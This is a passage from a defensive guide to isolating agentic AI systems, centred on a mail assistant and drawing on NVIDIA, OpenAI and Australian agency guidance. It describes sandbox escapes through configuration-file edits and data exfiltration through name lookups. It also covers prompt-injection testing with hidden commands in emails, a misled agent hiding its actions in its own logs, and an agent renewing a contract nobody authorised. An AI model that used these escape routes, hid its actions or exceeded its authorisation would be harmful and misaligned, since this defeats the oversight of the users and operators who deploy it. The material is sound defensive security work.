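The mail assistant also runs code to add up figures, and coding agents run much more code. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI red team, lists three controls as mandatory for such agents.

The first control blocks network connections except to approved destinations, so that a misled agent cannot upload data or give an attacker remote access. Another stops the agent from writing files outside its workspace, because some files there run automatically when a user opens a command line, and others can redirect the user's data to an attacker's address.

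The remaining mandatory control stops the agent from changing configuration files, even inside the workspace. Hooks and tool servers often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that changes their settings can escape it. NVIDIA would let users edit these files by hand but would not let them approve the agent's edits. This rule would have prevented several of the Cursor escapes if it had covered every name and location that the software accepts for its settings.

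NVIDIA says the operating system should enforce these limits on every process in the sandbox, because a harness cannot monitor other programs that an approved command starts. Attackers exploit this by using an approved tool to call a forbidden one.

NVIDIA recommends sending name lookups only to designated trusted resolvers, the servers that answer them. The resolver also has to refuse lookups for names the agent has no reason to look up. Otherwise, lookups could still carry data out, as they did in AWS's sandbox mode.

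NVIDIA recommends but does not require secret injection, in which a component outside the sandbox supplies the credentials, as in Anthropic's hosted agent service. It should be mandatory for the mail assistant, because a thief with the mailbox token could read the user's mail directly until the token expired or someone revoked it. OpenAI likewise advises using short-lived credentials for a single task and keeping them outside the context window. A misled agent can still misuse a secret it can't see, so the component that adds the secret also has to check the request.

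For everything else, NVIDIA proposes four tiers:

- company-wide prohibitions that no user can override
- free reading and writing inside the workspace, except for configuration files
- named exceptions that a particular function needs
- refusal by default, with approval for individual actions

Checks also have to happen when the agent acts. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a customer support agent that checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker takes over its scheduling component, and the agent then uses its old permissions to change customers' accounts. OpenAI says that a control should be as close as possible to the effect it limits, so a payment service should enforce its own spending limit even if the harness has one.

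A second model can review doubtful actions, but OpenAI distinguishes such advisory checks from enforced limits. It says these checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

### Attacking the finished system

A tester can check a deterministic control as *PerMIT* does, by sending the forbidden tool call directly instead of waiting for the model to make it. The control has failed if, for example, the harness sends a tax return to an unknown address.

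Designers need to use adaptive attacks when they test the model's own resistance. OpenAI suggests putting harmful instructions inside otherwise useful content, then following the attack through to the affected system. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend repeating tests with different tools, levels of autonomy and access to resources, since a result from one setup may not hold in another.

A clean result means little unless the test was large. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate $p$ still compatible with that result, at the 95% confidence level, is given by

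$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 failed attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attacks, and the result applies only to attacks like those in the test. Nasr and colleagues' automated search usually needed only a few dozen queries to break a weak defence. A small team therefore has the resources to find out whether its system is easy to break, but not to show that it is safe.

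### Logs and recovery

David C suggests logging enough to detect suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. OpenAI is more cautious about logging content, because a complete log of what a mail assistant reads and writes becomes another store of private mail. It recommends recording who started the task, what the tool did and where it sent data, which approvals it had, and what changed, while redacting sensitive text.

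A designer should prioritize the record of the assistant's actions. If the assistant also keeps full text to help investigators, it should store that text separately and for a limited time. The ACSC, part of Australia's ASD, and its partners add that agents should not be able to write to their own logs, so that a misled agent cannot hide what it did. ASD (2026) also advises having a way to interrupt or halt an agent.

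OpenAI divides the response to an incident into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. Responders need to be able to stop a task and also cancel its access tokens, because a token that another service already holds still works after the task stops, and cancelling it does not stop work already under way.

For the mail assistant, they would end the running task, revoke its access to the mailbox and block the tool or address involved. They would then check the sent mail and delete any memory entries that came from the malicious email. They can find those entries only if the harness recorded each entry's source.

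Designers should put their strictest limits on disclosure and other actions that they can't reverse. Deleted files may be recoverable from a backup, but information can't be made private again once someone has read it.

### An audit of the four assumptions

The following table turns the procedure into a check of each isolation assumption.

| Assumption | How to test it | Control | Remaining risk |
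|---|---|---|---|
| Text keeps its rank | Hide commands in useful emails and revise them until one works | Train the model and mark outside text, but give no tools to the model that reads email | False facts, and attacks that nobody tried |
| Permissions bound tool use | Make forbidden calls directly, then combine permitted ones | Fix recipients, check every call and require approval for attachments | A permitted action that helps the stranger, or a careless approval |
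| The sandbox bounds effects | From inside, try outside addresses, name lookups, local services and configuration files | Use operating-system limits, a short list of network destinations and credentials held outside | Allowed services that accept an attacker's account, and files that run later on the host |
| Memory and users' data stay separate | Store a distinctive value in one session or account, and look for it in another | Keep a separate store for each user and record the source of every entry | False notes that mislead the user, and shared services that nobody listed |

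### Where the advice conflicts

The six agencies recommend filters that detect prompt injections. David C, whose organisation helped write the agencies' guidance, warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can always find another wording, and he distrusts any product that claims to stop prompt injection. The two positions are partly compatible, since the agencies say that input controls only "partially mitigate" the risks. A designer can resolve the question for a particular product by asking whether the product would be acceptable with the filter switched off. If not, it relies on a defence that adaptive attackers regularly defeat.

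The disagreement over human approval is harder to resolve. Meta prefers to satisfy its rule with approvals and ordinary software guardrails, but admits that users may confirm warnings blindly. Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, objects that approval shifts the burden to the user. NVIDIA also warns that people get used to approving, yet it wants a new approval each time an action breaks the isolation rules.

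NVIDIA's position works only if approval requests are rare, so it also recommends narrow lists of actions that need no approval. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, which supports keeping approvals for the few actions that matter most. OpenAI would show reviewers the proposed effect and its destination instead of only a familiar tool name. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that reviewing an email is much harder through a voice assistant than on a desktop computer. Even a careful reader can miss data hidden in characters that the screen doesn't display, so ordinary code should remove these characters before the review.

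The resources that security controls require get less attention than they should. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a cryptographic identity for each agent, fresh proof of that identity before every privileged call, and several independent monitoring systems. A company with three engineers could not do all this, though a large bank could.

A small team can improve isolation by limiting what the agent can access and do. Removing a tool, issuing a read-only token, restricting messages to a fixed recipient and blocking external images all take little engineering. The main drawback is lost convenience. The team can also buy a hosted agent and leave the sandbox to the provider, but according to OpenAI, the customer still has to decide what data the agent may see and what it may do with that data.

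### When to leave the model out

David C says that a language model may be the wrong choice if a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after these steps. Taken literally, the six agencies' restriction to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would rule out an assistant with access to a whole mailbox. Many people will accept that risk for their own mail. A law firm or a hospital has less reason to accept it, because much of the harm would fall on clients or patients who never agreed to the risk.

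Software with fixed rules is often enough. OpenAI compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent would each process an invoice. In its example, the agent detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to continue its work. The vendor and the amount may be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to sign a new contract. An employee would recognise the new commitment and ask first, and conventional software would stop because renewal falls outside its rules. A company whose invoices arrive in a standard format gains little by giving that decision to a model.

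A model is also a poor choice when an action is irreversible and depends on a claim the agent can't verify. An email announcing a supplier's new bank details is a typical case. A model can flag the email, but someone should call the supplier on a number the company already has before paying.

Meta concedes that some popular uses do not fit its rule, such as background work where human approval would be disruptive. An assistant that answers a user's mail overnight has all three risky properties while the user is asleep and can't approve its replies. It could instead sort the mail and leave drafts for the morning. For anything that can't wait, an ordinary automatic reply would be safer than one the assistant writes.

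The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task is necessary. Someone who collects twenty quotes for a survey could ask each firm to enter its price in a web form. A few lines of code could then compare the prices with the budget, and she could read any comments herself.
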